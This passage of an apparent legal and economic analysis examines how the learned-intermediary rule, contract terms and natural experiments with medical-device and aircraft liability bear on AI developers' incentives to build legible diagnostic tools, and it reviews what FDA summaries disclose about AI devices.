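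Sterling Drug argued that it had no duty to warn about such a rare reaction. Makers of ordinary retail products had won similar cases, partly because a printed warning doesn't help customers who don't know they have an allergy. The court replied that a prescription drug reaches the patient through a doctor, a "learned intermediary", who has an excellent chance of preventing the injury if they know about the side effect and its symptoms. The learned intermediary first appeared in the law as a reason to require a warning.

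The company also argued that Cornish's doctors had negligently failed to keep up with the medical literature. The court rejected this argument because, if the company had not made reasonable efforts to warn the doctors, it was liable "regardless of anything the doctors may or may not have done". By that reasoning, having a human reviewer does not protect a developer from liability if the developer failed to warn the reviewer.

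Later courts have mostly used the rule to limit what makers owe to patients. The Texas Supreme Court explained the reasons in *Centocor, Inc. v. Patricia Hamilton and Thomas Hamilton v. Michael G. Bullen* (2012). Prescription drugs are complex and affect people differently, the doctor knows both the drug and the patient, and patients can get the drug only through a doctor. The court also thought it better for patients to hear about risks from their own doctor, even if the company could reach them directly.

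Reed Smith's *One Headcount to Learned Intermediary Rule Them All*, a survey written to help defence lawyers, finds precedent for the rule in all fifty states, many of which apply it to medical devices as well as drugs. In the Texas case, the state medical association asked the court to reject the rule and make drug companies responsible for warning patients, while the drug industry's trade association supported the company.

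### What a maker has to tell the doctor

In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, Groban (2024) wrote for the California Supreme Court that a maker must warn doctors about any risk that is more than negligible and that the medical community doesn't generally know about. The maker need not warn about speculative or remote risks, or ones that doctors already know about. Under strict liability, the duty includes risks that the maker could have discovered with the best scientific knowledge available at the time.

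Applied to AI, the rule would reward some disclosure, because a developer that hides a known weakness gets no protection. A developer also couldn't safely avoid testing its tool on an obvious group of patients, since a court might find that it could have discovered the problem. But under the exception for known risks, once doctors generally know that image-reading tools do worse on kinds of patients who were rare in the training data, a developer could argue that it needn't repeat the point. A patient would answer that knowing the general tendency doesn't tell doctors how much worse this particular tool does on those patients.

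Courts have also made exceptions to the rule, and the Texas Supreme Court has surveyed them. A minority of courts make one for oral contraceptives. New Jersey's highest court made one in 1999 for drugs that companies advertise directly to patients, though many other courts have declined to follow it. West Virginia's highest court rejected the whole rule in 2007 because it needed so many exceptions, but by Reed Smith's count that state, too, now has precedent for the rule.

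The exception to the rule closest to AI covers mass polio vaccination, where no doctor exercised judgement for the individual patient. A tool that clears thousands of scans without a radiologist opening them likewise has no intermediary. But the federal appeals court that applied the exception to polio vaccines later limited it to cases with no doctor-patient relationship. A hurried signature from the patient's own doctor would therefore probably keep the rule in place.

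### Would a better warning have changed anything?

A patient who proves that a warning was inadequate must also prove that the inadequacy caused the injury. Michelle Himes had electroconvulsive therapy 26 times for severe depression, after at least nine drugs had failed. She alleges that it caused brain damage and permanent memory loss, and that Somatics, which made the device, never disclosed those risks to her doctor. The trial court ruled for Somatics because she had no evidence that a stronger warning would have changed the doctor's decision to use the treatment.

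In Himes, the California Supreme Court held that a patient can also prove causation by showing that her doctor would have passed on the stronger warning, and that an objectively prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment despite the doctor's recommendation. What she now believes she would have done doesn't settle the matter. The court acknowledged that some courts elsewhere look only at the doctor's decision. Boranian, who writes from the defence side, complains that plaintiffs are already trying to stretch the ruling.

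Claims still fail when plaintiffs cannot prove causation. In the Texas case, the jury had put 85% of the responsibility on the drug company and 15% on two of the patient's doctors. But all her doctors already knew about the risk, and Groban notes that the Texas court found no evidence that a different warning would have changed what they or the patient did. In March 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for Eli Lilly in a stroke case because the plaintiff had not shown causation under the learned-intermediary rule, according to Hollingsworth LLP's *Non-Prescribing Treating Physicians and Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2026).

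The argument that Himes allowed fits AI poorly because patients, who decide whether to have electroconvulsive therapy, seldom decide whether software reads their scan. A patient with a missed tumour would more naturally argue that a properly warned radiologist would have looked again or ordered another test. The developer could respond with evidence that radiologists at that hospital ignored the warnings they did receive. Over-reliance on the tool would then make the claim harder to win, even though it also makes the tool more dangerous.

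Somatics similarly argued that Himes's doctor had never read any of the material the company sent. The California court left open whether that would defeat her claim. The Eighth Circuit refused to let Sterling Drug blame inattentive doctors, which weighs against Somatics's argument.

### A tool that is weak on one group of patients

Suppose a scan-reading tool performs badly on patients with scarred lungs, and its developer knows this. At one hospital, the tool misses ten tumours a year in these patients (all figures here are invented). The developer can sell the tool in three versions.

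With no warning, the radiologists catch three of the ten tumours themselves. If the manual includes a warning that the tool misses one tumour in six among these patients, they catch four. In the third version, the tool also marks individual scans where its result is uncertain. It marks nine of the ten, and the radiologists find eight of those tumours on a second look.

| Version | Tumours that nobody catches | Claim for failure to warn | Claim for defective design |
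|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 7 | Strong, if the patient can prove that a warning would have helped | Possible |
| General warning | 6 | Probably fails | Possible, because a safer version exists |
| General warning and signals on individual scans | 2 | Probably fails | Weaker |

If each missed tumour leads to $500,000 in damages, the first version exposes the developer to as much as $3.5 million in warning claims. Adding one sentence to the manual removes most of that exposure but prevents only one missed tumour. Adding signals to individual scans prevents four more, but the sentence has already left the developer with almost no warning liability to avoid. The rule therefore gives the developer a reason to write the sentence but hardly any reason to add the signals.

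Even the $3.5 million may be too high. The general warning would have helped only one of the seven patients, so each would struggle to prove that it would probably have helped them. The less useful the standard warning is, the less a developer risks by leaving it out. The signals would have helped five of the seven, but a patient could use that fact only if the court decided that an adequate warning had to include the signals.

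There is a decent argument that it should. The Eighth Circuit expected doctors to prevent injuries because they would know the side effect's symptoms as well as its existence. A radiologist who knows that the tool misses one tumour in six among these patients, but not which one, can only re-read every such scan with extra care. The usual justification for the rule, that the prescribing doctor understands both the drug and the patient, is also weaker here, because a radiologist with an opaque tool understands the patient but knows little about why the tool gave its answer. Still, a court might well decide that re-reading the scans is the radiologist's job.

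### Claims about the design

The learned-intermediary rule limits claims for failure to warn, but not claims that a product was badly designed. Duffourc and Gerke (2024), in *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era*, treat design as a separate ground for suing the makers of opaque medical AI. They expect the overwhelming majority of American courts to weigh the tool's risks against its benefits and, in doing so, to consider whether a reasonable alternative design existed when it went on sale.

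The third version of the scan tool could be that alternative. A patient could argue that the developer should have built the signals because they would have prevented most of the remaining missed tumours at a reasonable cost. If courts accepted such arguments, design claims would give developers an incentive to build legible tools, whereas warning claims mostly do not.

Developers would have defences here too. Courts have exempted some drugs and devices from strict liability for their design because they were "unavoidably unsafe", meaning that the best available research could not make them safe and that their benefits justified the risk. Duffourc and Gerke think that opaque medical AI may receive similar treatment. This defence is much stronger for a developer whose network nobody knows how to interpret than for one that left out a calibrated confidence display, which engineers know how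 to build. Federal law also blocks some claims over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review.

Duffourc and Gerke expect some injured patients to have no successful claim. This is likely when, among other things, the tool worked as designed, its maker complied with safety regulations, and the harmful output came from reasoning that nobody can interpret.

After the sale, a maker must also keep reviewing research and reports of harm to make sure its warnings are still sufficient. For an AI developer, this should mean measuring how the tool performs in use. Software complicates this duty because an update can fix one weakness and create another. Holland & Knight's *Digital Health Liability Law in Flux* (2026) lists, among the questions lawyers are watching, how this duty and the learned-intermediary rule apply to software that changes over time.

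### Calling a product "assistive"

The rule protects a company only if there is an intermediary, and defence lawyers have advised AI companies to make sure there is one. Crowell & Moring's *Shifting Liability* (2020), a law firm's note to clients, warns about tools that bypass doctors, such as those that identify normal scans which no doctor then reviews. The developer of such a tool could lose the learned-intermediary defence or face malpractice claims. The firm suggests that companies make clear in their warnings, instructions and marketing that a doctor should review every AI decision. It also says doctors should not trust the AI over their own judgement, particularly when it concludes that a finding needs no follow-up.

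A company can follow this advice by calling its product "assistive," without changing the software or giving the doctor anything that would help with the review. The learned-intermediary rule requires only an adequate warning, whereas the FDA's exclusion for decision-support software requires that professionals be able to review the basis for a recommendation. Where an oversight mandate already requires a doctor to make the decision, the developer doesn't have to persuade its customers to keep one involved.

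The label may not protect a company whose product encourages people to ignore it. Lanphear's *AI Enters the Exam Room* considers consumer AI health tools from a defence lawyer's point of view. Lanphear expects plaintiffs to argue that a disclaimer is inadequate when the design invites the use it warns against, and notes that courts have been sceptical of companies that blame misuse in such cases. A developer that promises radiologists they can read twice as many scans would face the same argument, because they can't work twice as fast and still check every output as carefully as before.

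Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) raises the possibility that AI could itself become the learned intermediary between a drug company and a patient. The law firm suggests that the reasons for the rule are stronger when a doctor and an AI system make the same recommendation. That is true only if they reach it independently, because a doctor who accepts the system's recommendation without checking it adds no second opinion.

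No court appears to have applied the learned-intermediary rule to a diagnostic AI tool yet, so these applications remain predictions. The closest rulings address whether software is a product, which matters because strict product liability covers only products. Courts traditionally treated software more like a service, but Lanphear reports that this view is eroding. In 2023 a federal court in California let claims proceed over the design of particular social media features, and in 2024 one in Florida held that the dating app Grindr was a product. If courts also treat medical AI as a product, patients will find it easier to bring product liability claims, and developers would raise the learned-intermediary defence against those claims.

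### What the contract does with the liability

Whatever a court decides about the patient's claim, the developer and the hospital may already have agreed on who finally pays. Tschider argues that contract terms help to distance AI companies from the harm their products cause. Four kinds matter most here:

- A *liability cap* limits what the developer can owe the hospital, for example to one year's fees.
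- A *disclaimer* removes promises about quality that the law would otherwise read into the sale, so the hospital takes the tool "as is".
- In a *hold-harmless clause*, the hospital agrees not to pursue the developer for certain losses.
- An *indemnity* obliges one side to cover the other's losses when somebody else sues. It can run in either direction.

Suppose a hospital pays $100,000 a year for a developer's tool. A patient wins $500,000, and the court finds the hospital and the developer equally at fault. The law lets the patient collect the whole sum from either of them, and the patient chooses the hospital.

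| Term in the contract | Hospital finally pays | Developer finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Cap of one year's fees | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Hospital holds the developer harmless | $500,000 | $0 |
| Hospital indemnifies the developer | $500,000 | $0 |
| Developer indemnifies the hospital | $0 | $500,000 |

A cap or a hold-harmless clause may not help the developer much if the patient sues it directly, because the patient never signed the contract. An indemnity still protects the developer, since the hospital must reimburse it. Even a developer that a jury held 85% responsible, like the drug company in the Texas case, could pass the cost to the hospital. Much depends on the contract's wording, and courts may refuse to enforce some terms.

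Developers and hospitals usually keep their contracts private, so outsiders can't easily tell how common each term is. Even if they could, they still wouldn't know how the terms affect developers' incentives, because a hospital that understands the risk it accepts under a liability cap can negotiate a lower price, which can offset the cap's effect.

Contracts could also reward legibility more directly than tort law does. A hospital can't check a tool's calibration before buying it, but it can after a year of use. The developer could promise to refund part of the fee unless 75% to 85% of the findings the tool marks as 80% likely prove correct. The hospital could then pay for calibration without relying on the sales demonstration. If the developer instead disclaims every warranty, the hospital may have no remedy when the confidence scores turn out to be worthless.

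Developers don't always try to pass liability to their customers. Microsoft promised in 2023 to defend customers against copyright claims, and some developers of autonomous diagnostic systems accept responsibility for those systems' errors. These examples are weaker evidence about oversight mandates, because a copyright claim doesn't depend on a doctor's judgement and an autonomous system has no reviewer to blame.

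A stronger counterexample would be a developer that covered liability for tumours missed in scans a radiologist had signed off. The developer would probably require the radiologist to follow the instructions for use. This would resemble De Chiara and colleagues' conditional rule, under which the developer pays only if the expert checked. But the developer writes those instructions and could make them so demanding that the indemnity would almost never apply.

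### Tschider's proposal

Tschider proposes a statute that would shift liability from "humans in the loop" to "humans outside the loop", meaning the people who select the data and design, train, test and tune the system. Their choices largely determine whether the system is safe. Reviewers usually don't know the range of decisions it can make or how it can malfunction, so they can't make up for poor design. Tschider objects that people have become the safety mechanism in otherwise unsafe systems. The statute would also regulate design, testing and governance, and give injured people a right to sue.

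Tschider is also concerned about consumers whom companies expect to supervise products they don't understand. These consumers may be the ones who get hurt, and the law can treat them more harshly than a patient who had no part in checking the scan, because they may share the fault for their injury. In a minority of American states, people who are partly at fault recover nothing. Other states reduce the award by their share of the fault, and some deny it altogether if that share exceeds half.

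Developers that bear the liability might invest in accuracy and neglect legibility, as the economic models suggest. Tschider's design and testing duties could correct this if they required developers to test whether reviewers can recognise a wrong output.

The statute would also need to restrict indemnities from customers. Otherwise a developer with enough bargaining power could use the contract to make the hospital cover the new liability.

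## Natural experiments with liability in medical devices and small aircraft

Nobody can yet observe how AI developers would respond to a statute like Tschider's, but legislatures and courts have often changed who pays for accidents with older products. A legal change can serve as an experiment when it alters liability for one group but not for a similar one. If the two groups had been following the same trend, the change probably caused any gap that opens between them afterwards.

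### Doctors' liability and the demand for devices

Since the 1980s, many US states have capped the damages that injured patients can win for pain and suffering. The caps make malpractice claims less costly for doctors, and patients bring fewer of them. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo 2017) examines whether the caps affected the invention of medical devices. This is probably the closest test of whether a reviewer's liability is passed through to a developer in prices, because the doctor who uses a device is often the person the patient sues.

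In their model, a doctor who is choosing between an old device and a new one cares about the patient and about lawsuits. Suppose the new device brings an extra benefit worth *b* and lowers the chance of a bad outcome by *r*, and each bad outcome costs the doctor *C* in expected legal trouble. The most the doctor will pay to switch is then

*b* + *rC*

Insurance doesn't remove *C*, because a claim also takes up the doctor's time, causes stress and harms their reputation. Galasso and Luo cite a study in which the average physician spent about 11% of a forty-year career with an open malpractice claim.

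A cap lowers *C*, which affects safe and risky devices differently. In this invented example, one new device cuts the chance of a bad outcome from 2% to 1% but is otherwise no better for patients. Another brings a benefit worth $300 but raises the chance from 2% to 3%.

| New device | Value to the doctor if *C* is $50,000 | Value to the doctor if *C* is $25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Safer, no other benefit | $500 | $250 |
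| Better for patients, but riskier | −$200 (refuses it) | $50 (buys it) |

The cap halves what the doctor will pay for the safer device and creates a market for the riskier one. In theory, caps could therefore either increase or reduce invention overall. The model predicts that a reduction is more likely in specialties where patients sue often, because doctors there buy more devices to protect themselves from lawsuits.

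The 2016 working-paper version covers all fifty states and Washington, DC, from 1985 to 2005. During that time, 25 states adopted, dropped or otherwise changed a cap. Galasso and Luo compared each state's medical device patents in years with and without a cap, allowing for national trends and lasting differences between states. Patenting was about 14% lower with a cap, or about four fewer patents a year out of 28 in a typical state.

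Several checks support the result. Caps had no clear effect on patents for non-medical measuring instruments. When Texas and Ohio dropped their caps, device patenting rose by about 48 patents a year in Texas and 63 in Ohio, compared with similar states. Caps reduced patents by about 17% in surgery and orthopaedics, where about one doctor in five faces a claim each year, but made little difference in dentistry and optics, where claims are rare. Most of the fall was in patents of middling importance, judged by how often later patents cited them.

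These results count against the claim that oversight mandates weaken developers' incentives. If doctors who face less liability want fewer protective devices, a mandate that increases their liability should make them want more. Some of the devices that Galasso and Luo expect doctors to buy defensively resemble legible AI. Monitoring equipment, for example, helps a doctor notice that something is going wrong, although Galasso and Luo do not estimate the effect on monitoring equipment separately.

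But this reading doesn't fit well with where the effect appeared. Galasso and Luo found that caps in other states made little difference to inventors, even though device companies can sell to hospitals nationwide, so a cap in Texas should matter to an inventor in Massachusetts. The fall was concentrated among inventors who lived in the state with the cap, which seems to be partly because doctors invent devices themselves. About 19% of the device patents from 1990 to 1996 listed a physician as an inventor. The fall was statistically significant for these patents, while for the rest it was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

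Some of the effect that Galasso and Luo measured may not depend on buyers and prices, because a surgeon who fears being sued over a difficult delivery can design an instrument that makes it easier. That part of the effect would be much weaker for AI, because a radiologist who fears being sued over an opaque neural network usually can't redesign it and has to hope that the hospital will ask for something better and that the developer will respond.

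The caps may also have protected device makers as well as doctors, since most of them applied to injury claims generally. Galasso and Luo consider this unlikely to explain their results, partly because federal law overrides state claims over devices the FDA has reviewed. They also note that much of the equipment doctors buy to protect themselves from liability is unlikely to attract product claims.

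The fall was also slow, taking five or six years to become substantial in the states where caps made a visible difference. Researchers looking for the effect of an AI oversight mandate after two years could easily miss it, and after six years the technology might have changed too much for a clean comparison.

### Lawsuits against device makers

If lawsuits push makers towards safer products, a mandate that protects developers from lawsuits would remove some of that pressure. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied the effects of patients suing medical device makers directly. They tracked 45 leading device companies' applications to the FDA for new products from 1995 to 2020, sorted into about 2,000 narrow categories such as a particular type of hip implant. They matched these to mass lawsuits, in which a single federal judge handles the early stages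 of similar claims from around the country. Patients filed more than 215,000 claims against 16 of the companies, but in only 28 categories.

While a lawsuit was active, the sued company's chance of applying for a new product in the affected category fell by about 40%. The typical lawsuit lasted about seven years. Rivals in the same category also slowed, though by less. The effect didn't spread to the companies' other products, and it disappeared by about the second year after the lawsuit ended. The companies kept patenting throughout, so they seem to have delayed new products without giving up on research.

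The companies may have delayed because patients' lawyers might present a redesign made during a lawsuit as evidence that the original device was defective. States differ on whether a jury can hear this evidence. Applications stayed low for as long as the lawsuit lasted, whether three years or ten, which suggests that companies were waiting for the case to end and not just taking time to improve the product.

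For AI, this is a serious drawback of relying on lawsuits. A developer facing claims over missed tumours might have a confidence display ready but withhold it on its lawyers' advice, for fear of creating evidence. The same fear creates the incentive to avoid testing that Ramakrishnan describes.

The devices themselves appear to have become safer. The share of problem reports that involved injury or death was about 21 percentage points lower for devices introduced during litigation than for the same company's earlier devices in that category, and about 47 points lower for devices introduced afterward. However, Galasso and Luo had no figures on how often doctors used each device, and they warn that doctors may have avoided using the new devices on their sickest patients.

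Patents give a second measure that doesn't depend on use. Galasso and Luo searched the titles and abstracts of about 114,000 device patents for words related to safety, such as "reliable", or to problems, such as "failure". Companies' research temporarily moved towards safety during litigation. The share of their patents that used these words rose by about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 6.6% of patents overall, and returned to normal once the litigation ended.

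### Failures that the public could not see

Lawyers need to know about a problem before they can sue over it. The FDA usually publishes the reports it receives about device failures, and law firms search them for possible cases. From 1999 to 2019, however, the agency ran a separate system that let makers of about 100 types of device report failures in bulk. It received 5.8 million of these reports and released none until a news organisation revealed the system in 2019. A former head of the FDA said he hadn't known about it.

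This let Galasso and Luo compare publicly reported device failures with hidden ones. An extra thousand public reports in a year was associated with a rise of about 0.4 percentage points in the chance of litigation over a company's product, roughly doubling the average chance. An extra thousand hidden reports made no difference.

The result matters for opaque AI because many of its failures never become visible. When a jaw implant breaks apart, the patient is in pain and the surgeon can see the fragments. When a scan tool misses a tumour, its output looks the same as a correct "clear" until the patient falls ill, and even then someone has to recheck the scan. Such failures would seldom reach a public database, so the developer may avoid lawsuits even apart from the difficulty of proving a defect.

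### *Riegel v. Medtronic*

American law also protects some makers from lawsuits because a regulator has already examined their product. The riskiest medical devices, such as pacemakers, need *premarket approval*, which requires the maker to give the FDA scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective. Moderate-risk devices, such as X-ray machines, usually go through a lighter process called *510(k)*, in which the maker only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

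In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval shields a device's maker from state liability claims over the aspects of the device the FDA has reviewed, which typically include its design. Lawyers call this *preemption*, because federal law displaces state law. Its defenders argue that the FDA weighs a device's benefits for all patients, whereas a jury sees only the patient who was injured. The ruling left makers of 510(k) devices open to such claims, because a finding of equivalence doesn't establish that a device is safe.

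Galasso and Luo compared devices with premarket approval to high-risk 510(k) devices before and after the ruling. The chance of active litigation fell by about three percentage points more for the approved devices. Lawsuits over approved devices also stopped slowing the introduction of new devices. Galasso and Luo suggest that the remaining cases concerned manufacturing faults, which give a company less reason to hold back a new design.

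The ruling matters for legibility because design claims are the most likely to give developers a reason to build legible products. If a scan tool had gone through premarket approval, *Riegel* would probably block a claim that the tool should have marked its uncertain results, and the developer's incentive would depend on what the FDA asked for. If the tool had gone through 510(k), the claim would survive. Galasso and Luo do not report whether makers of the protected devices spent less on safety after 2008, which would be the most useful comparison here.

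The history of preemption also weakens one argument in Galasso and Luo's study of damage caps. They reasoned that the caps must have worked mainly through doctors, because federal law already protected device makers from state claims. But they explain in a later paper that the scope of this protection was unclear until 2008, and that it never covered 510(k) devices, which account for most applications. Some of the 14% fall may therefore reflect lower liability for the makers themselves. That would suggest that makers invent less when their own liability falls, as critics of oversight mandates expect.

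Galasso and Luo also used the hidden reports and the *Riegel* ruling to check that lawsuits cause companies to delay new products. Both checks found an effect in the same direction, but they imply that litigation lowers the probability of a new application by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. The original estimate of about 40% is therefore a better guide to the size of the effect.

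### Suppliers who stopped selling

Liability can also fall on a company that has little to gain from a product and little control over its safety. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) studies such a case in medical implants.

Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints in the 1980s. The joints began to break apart inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the joints. Each joint contained about five cents' worth of the polymer, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars in total from the joints. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million, according to the 2019 version of the study.

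Other suppliers were facing lawsuits over silicone breast implants at about the same time, and many of them left the market. DuPont told customers in a January 1993 letter, reprinted in Galasso and Luo's online appendix, that it would phase out sales of its materials for permanent implants. It also stopped allowing anyone except direct customers with a contract to refer to its files on the materials.

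Galasso and Luo measured the effect on invention by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose own failures could have discouraged inventors. After 1990, implant patenting fell by about 36% relative to other devices. American inventors cut back more than foreign ones, who could more easily buy materials from suppliers outside the United States. The suppliers' polymer patenting didn't change, because implants were a tiny part of their business.

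The timing leaves some doubt about the cause. Implant patenting began to fall in 1990, but Dow Chemical and Dow Corning didn't stop supplying makers of permanent implants until 1992, and DuPont's letter came a year later. Inventors may have seen the shortage coming, or the early fall may have had other causes, such as fear of being sued themselves. But the gap widened as more suppliers left. In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

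Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where this could happen again, because many of the inventors are start-ups that might go bankrupt, leaving injured people to sue a larger supplier. Suppose a small company builds a tool for reading medical scans on a large AI developer's general-purpose model. If the small company fails and patients sue the developer, the developer may decide to stop supplying medical customers. Hay and Spier's proposal to make manufacturers pay the damages their customers cannot afford would work badly if courts extended it to a supplier like DuPont, which could do almost nothing to prevent the harm.

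DuPont's restriction on its files suggests that fear of liability could reduce legibility. A large developer might tell downstream companies less about how it trained and tested its model, and those companies would then have less to pass on to doctors. But the developer of a general-purpose model has far more influence over a scan tool's errors than DuPont had over the design of a jaw joint, so an exemption as broad as the 1998 law's would remove a useful incentive along with a harmful one.

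### Pilots who lost the right to sue

The studies of medical devices are about what people invent and sell. The best natural experiment on whether liability makes users more careful comes from small aircraft.

By the early 1990s, lawsuits over crashes had driven two of the main American makers, Cessna and Beech, out of the market for small planes. Makers could be sued over any plane they had ever built, including some from the 1930s. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended makers' liability for planes with fewer than 20 seats once they were 18 years old. The act immediately applied to about 65% of the small planes in use. If a defect caused one of these planes to crash, the pilot or the pilot's family could no longer recover damages from the maker.

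Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the law to test whether people take more care when nobody will compensate them for an accident. This is normally hard to measure because a change in liability affects both the product and its users, but here the makers had fixed the design long before. A plane built in 1977 turned 18 in 1995, and a plane of the same model built in 1980 turned 18 in 1998. Between those years, the two had the same design and safety features, but only the owner of the newer one could sue the maker. If planes became less likely to crash after they turned 18 under the new law, their owners and pilots must have changed their behaviour.

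According to a 2008 version of the paper, the data are a sample of 20,000 aircraft from the national register, matched to accident records from 1982 to 2003. Tabarrok's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) gives the published estimate that the end of makers' liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%.

Owners flew the exempt planes less often, and less often at night. They also wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often. According to the abstract, quoted in Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013), modest changes in the amount and type of flying explain most of the fall in accidents. An owner who cuts a plane's flying time from 100 hours a year to 90 lowers its yearly chance of an accident by about 10% without flying any more carefully. The equivalent for a radiologist would be to use the AI tool on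 fewer patients, which Lawton and colleagues expect.

The result still supports the assumption that users respond to liability. Pilots already had a strong reason to be careful, since they would be in the plane if it crashed, yet they changed their behaviour when they lost the right to sue. Radiologists don't share the patient's physical risk, so liability could affect them more. However, the pilots lost compensation for their own injuries, whereas a radiologist under an oversight mandate would owe damages to the patient, which an insurer or hospital would usually pay.

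The study holds design fixed, so it can't show how liability affects the design of new aircraft. Makers remained liable for a new plane's first 18 years, and the law did not change how they had built the planes in the study. This approach would be hard to repeat with AI because a developer can update every copy of an old tool overnight.

*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) concludes that a 775% rise in aircraft makers' liability costs between 1976 and 1986 cut sales of new planes by 90%. Owners kept flying old planes, and the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy home-built planes, which crash more often. The 90% figure may overstate the role of liability, because the same decade included a deep recession. Even so, the study suggests that developer liability could leave hospitals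 using older, less legible AI tools if it made new ones too expensive.

### From devices and aircraft to AI

The results look less contradictory when the table separates the people whose liability changed from the people who responded.

| Change | Whose liability changed | Who responded | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State damage caps | Fell for doctors, and perhaps for device makers | Inventors, especially doctors | About 14% fewer device patents |
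| Mass lawsuits | Device makers faced actual claims | The makers and, less strongly, their rivals | About 40% lower chance of a new product during litigation, but apparently safer devices |
| *Riegel v. Medtronic* | Fell for makers of devices with premarket approval | Patients' lawyers and the makers | Fewer lawsuits, which no longer delayed new products |
| Claims over implant materials | Rose for suppliers | Suppliers left, and implant inventors cut back | About 36% fewer implant patents |
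| 1994 aircraft law | Ended for makers of older planes, leaving users to bear their own losses | Owners and pilots | About 13.6% lower probability of an accident |

An oversight mandate would raise liability for doctors and lower it for developers. The damage-cap study suggests that raising doctors' liability would increase demand for protective tools, and the study of lawsuits suggests that lowering developers' liability would weaken the pressure on them to make their products safer. None of the experiments involved both changes for the same product, so they can't show which effect would be larger.

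These natural experiments make it hard to believe that liability generally stifles invention. In the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer*, Viscusi argues that unpredictable awards often block new products that would reduce accidents. The implant case fits that description, but the suppliers involved had almost nothing to gain from the market. The mass lawsuits delayed products only in narrow categories and didn't slow research. Viscusi's argument may apply better to unfamiliar designs. In an experiment that Galasso and Luo cite, judges preferred old products with known hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. Judges could be similarly biased against a new kind of interpretable model.

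A larger problem in applying these results to AI is that doctors can judge most devices by using them. A surgeon soon learns whether an instrument makes a difficult delivery easier, so fear of lawsuits can lead surgeons to demand a particular product. A radiologist can't judge the calibration of an AI tool that reads scans that way, so the damage-cap result may apply only to features that are easy to see, such as links to similar cases.

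None of the studies measured legibility. A patent for a better neural network counts the same as a patent for a display that helps doctors notice the network's mistakes, and a device can become safer by leaving its user with less to understand. A researcher could measure legibility more directly by repeating the patent search with words such as "explain", "confidence" and "uncertainty", then comparing AI developers whose customers face different liability rules. The search would miss improvements that developers never patent and include some patents for features that no doctor finds useful.

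## Medical and legal AI products on the market

We can test the claim more directly than by searching patents if we look at what developers already supply with products that a doctor or lawyer has to check. If oversight mandates do weaken developers' incentives to build legible AI, these products should come with little information about when they are likely to be wrong. A lack of such information would be weak evidence on its own, though, because trade secrets, technical limits and indifferent buyers could also cause it.

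### What makers of medical AI disclose

When the FDA authorises an AI device, the public can read a summary of the evidence behind it. These summaries are among the few documents that let outsiders compare hundreds of products.

In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) collected 1,105 summaries published between 2021 and 2025. A program searched them for about twenty words, such as "interpretable", "bias" and "usability". Seven researchers then judged whether each match was real evidence or just a mention. For example, a reference to a general engineering standard for usability didn't count. They set aside 586 summaries with no relevant evidence and scored the remaining 519 on six principles.

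| Principle | Examples of evidence that counted | Summaries with evidence | Share of the 519 | Share of all 1,105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Stress tests, repeatability, uncertainty estimates | 299 | 57.6% | 27.1% |
| Universality | Validation at several institutions | 174 | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Usability | Clinician feedback, tests with users | 136 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Fairness | Results for subgroups of patients | 130 | 25.0% | 11.8% |
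| Traceability | Logs, records of where data came from | 43 | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Explainability | Saliency maps, highlighted regions | 18 | 3.5% | 1.6% |

The last column is a recalculation that counts the 586 discarded summaries as having no evidence, which is the reason Salih and colleagues give for discarding them. On that basis, about 65% of all summaries had no evidence on any of the six principles.

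The standard for explainability was low, since a saliency map met it even if nobody had tested whether the map helped doctors. Calibration has no row of its own. Uncertainty estimates counted towards robustness, but most of the robustness evidence concerned whether a tool gives the same result when it repeats a measurement, which a badly calibrated tool can still do.

Other reviews of FDA documents found similar gaps. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices authorised in 2024. Fewer than a fifth of their summaries gave complete figures for sensitivity (the share of sick patients the tool identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Only 15.5% reported patients' race or ethnicity. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which also includes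 older products, found that summaries for 95.5% of devices omitted the demographics of test patients, and 91.3% included no assessment of bias.

These figures probably understate what doctors see. Many radiology tools outline suspicious regions, and their makers may not have thought this worth mentioning in a regulatory summary. A hospital may also get more information privately. Salih and colleagues also point out that missing evidence may reflect either a weakness in the device or a gap in public reporting.

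The share of the scored summaries with subgroup results rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, so makers can and do disclose more. Over the same period, the share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. It should have risen, because the safety of these products is supposed to depend on a doctor using them well. The share covering explainability never rose above 5.5%.

Trade secrets don't explain this pattern very well. A company might reasonably hide its training data or network architecture, but a table of error rates by patient group reveals little about either. Technical difficulty is also a weak excuse for not reporting calibration. A maker that has validated a tool on patients with known diagnoses already has most of the data it needs, if the tool produces a probability. Technical difficulty is a better excuse for a lack of interpretability, since there may be no known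 way to explain a large network faithfully.

That leaves weak demand, fear of creating evidence for lawsuits, and the regulator's own requirements. Under the 510(k) process, a new device may not need calibration data if the older device it resembles had none. The FDA asks for more in some categories. For example, it requires evidence that software that marks suspicious findings on medical images improves the performance of the people reading the images. This is close to the joint test of reviewer and machine that Crootof and colleagues want, though a tool could pass it by being more accurate without being any easier to understand.

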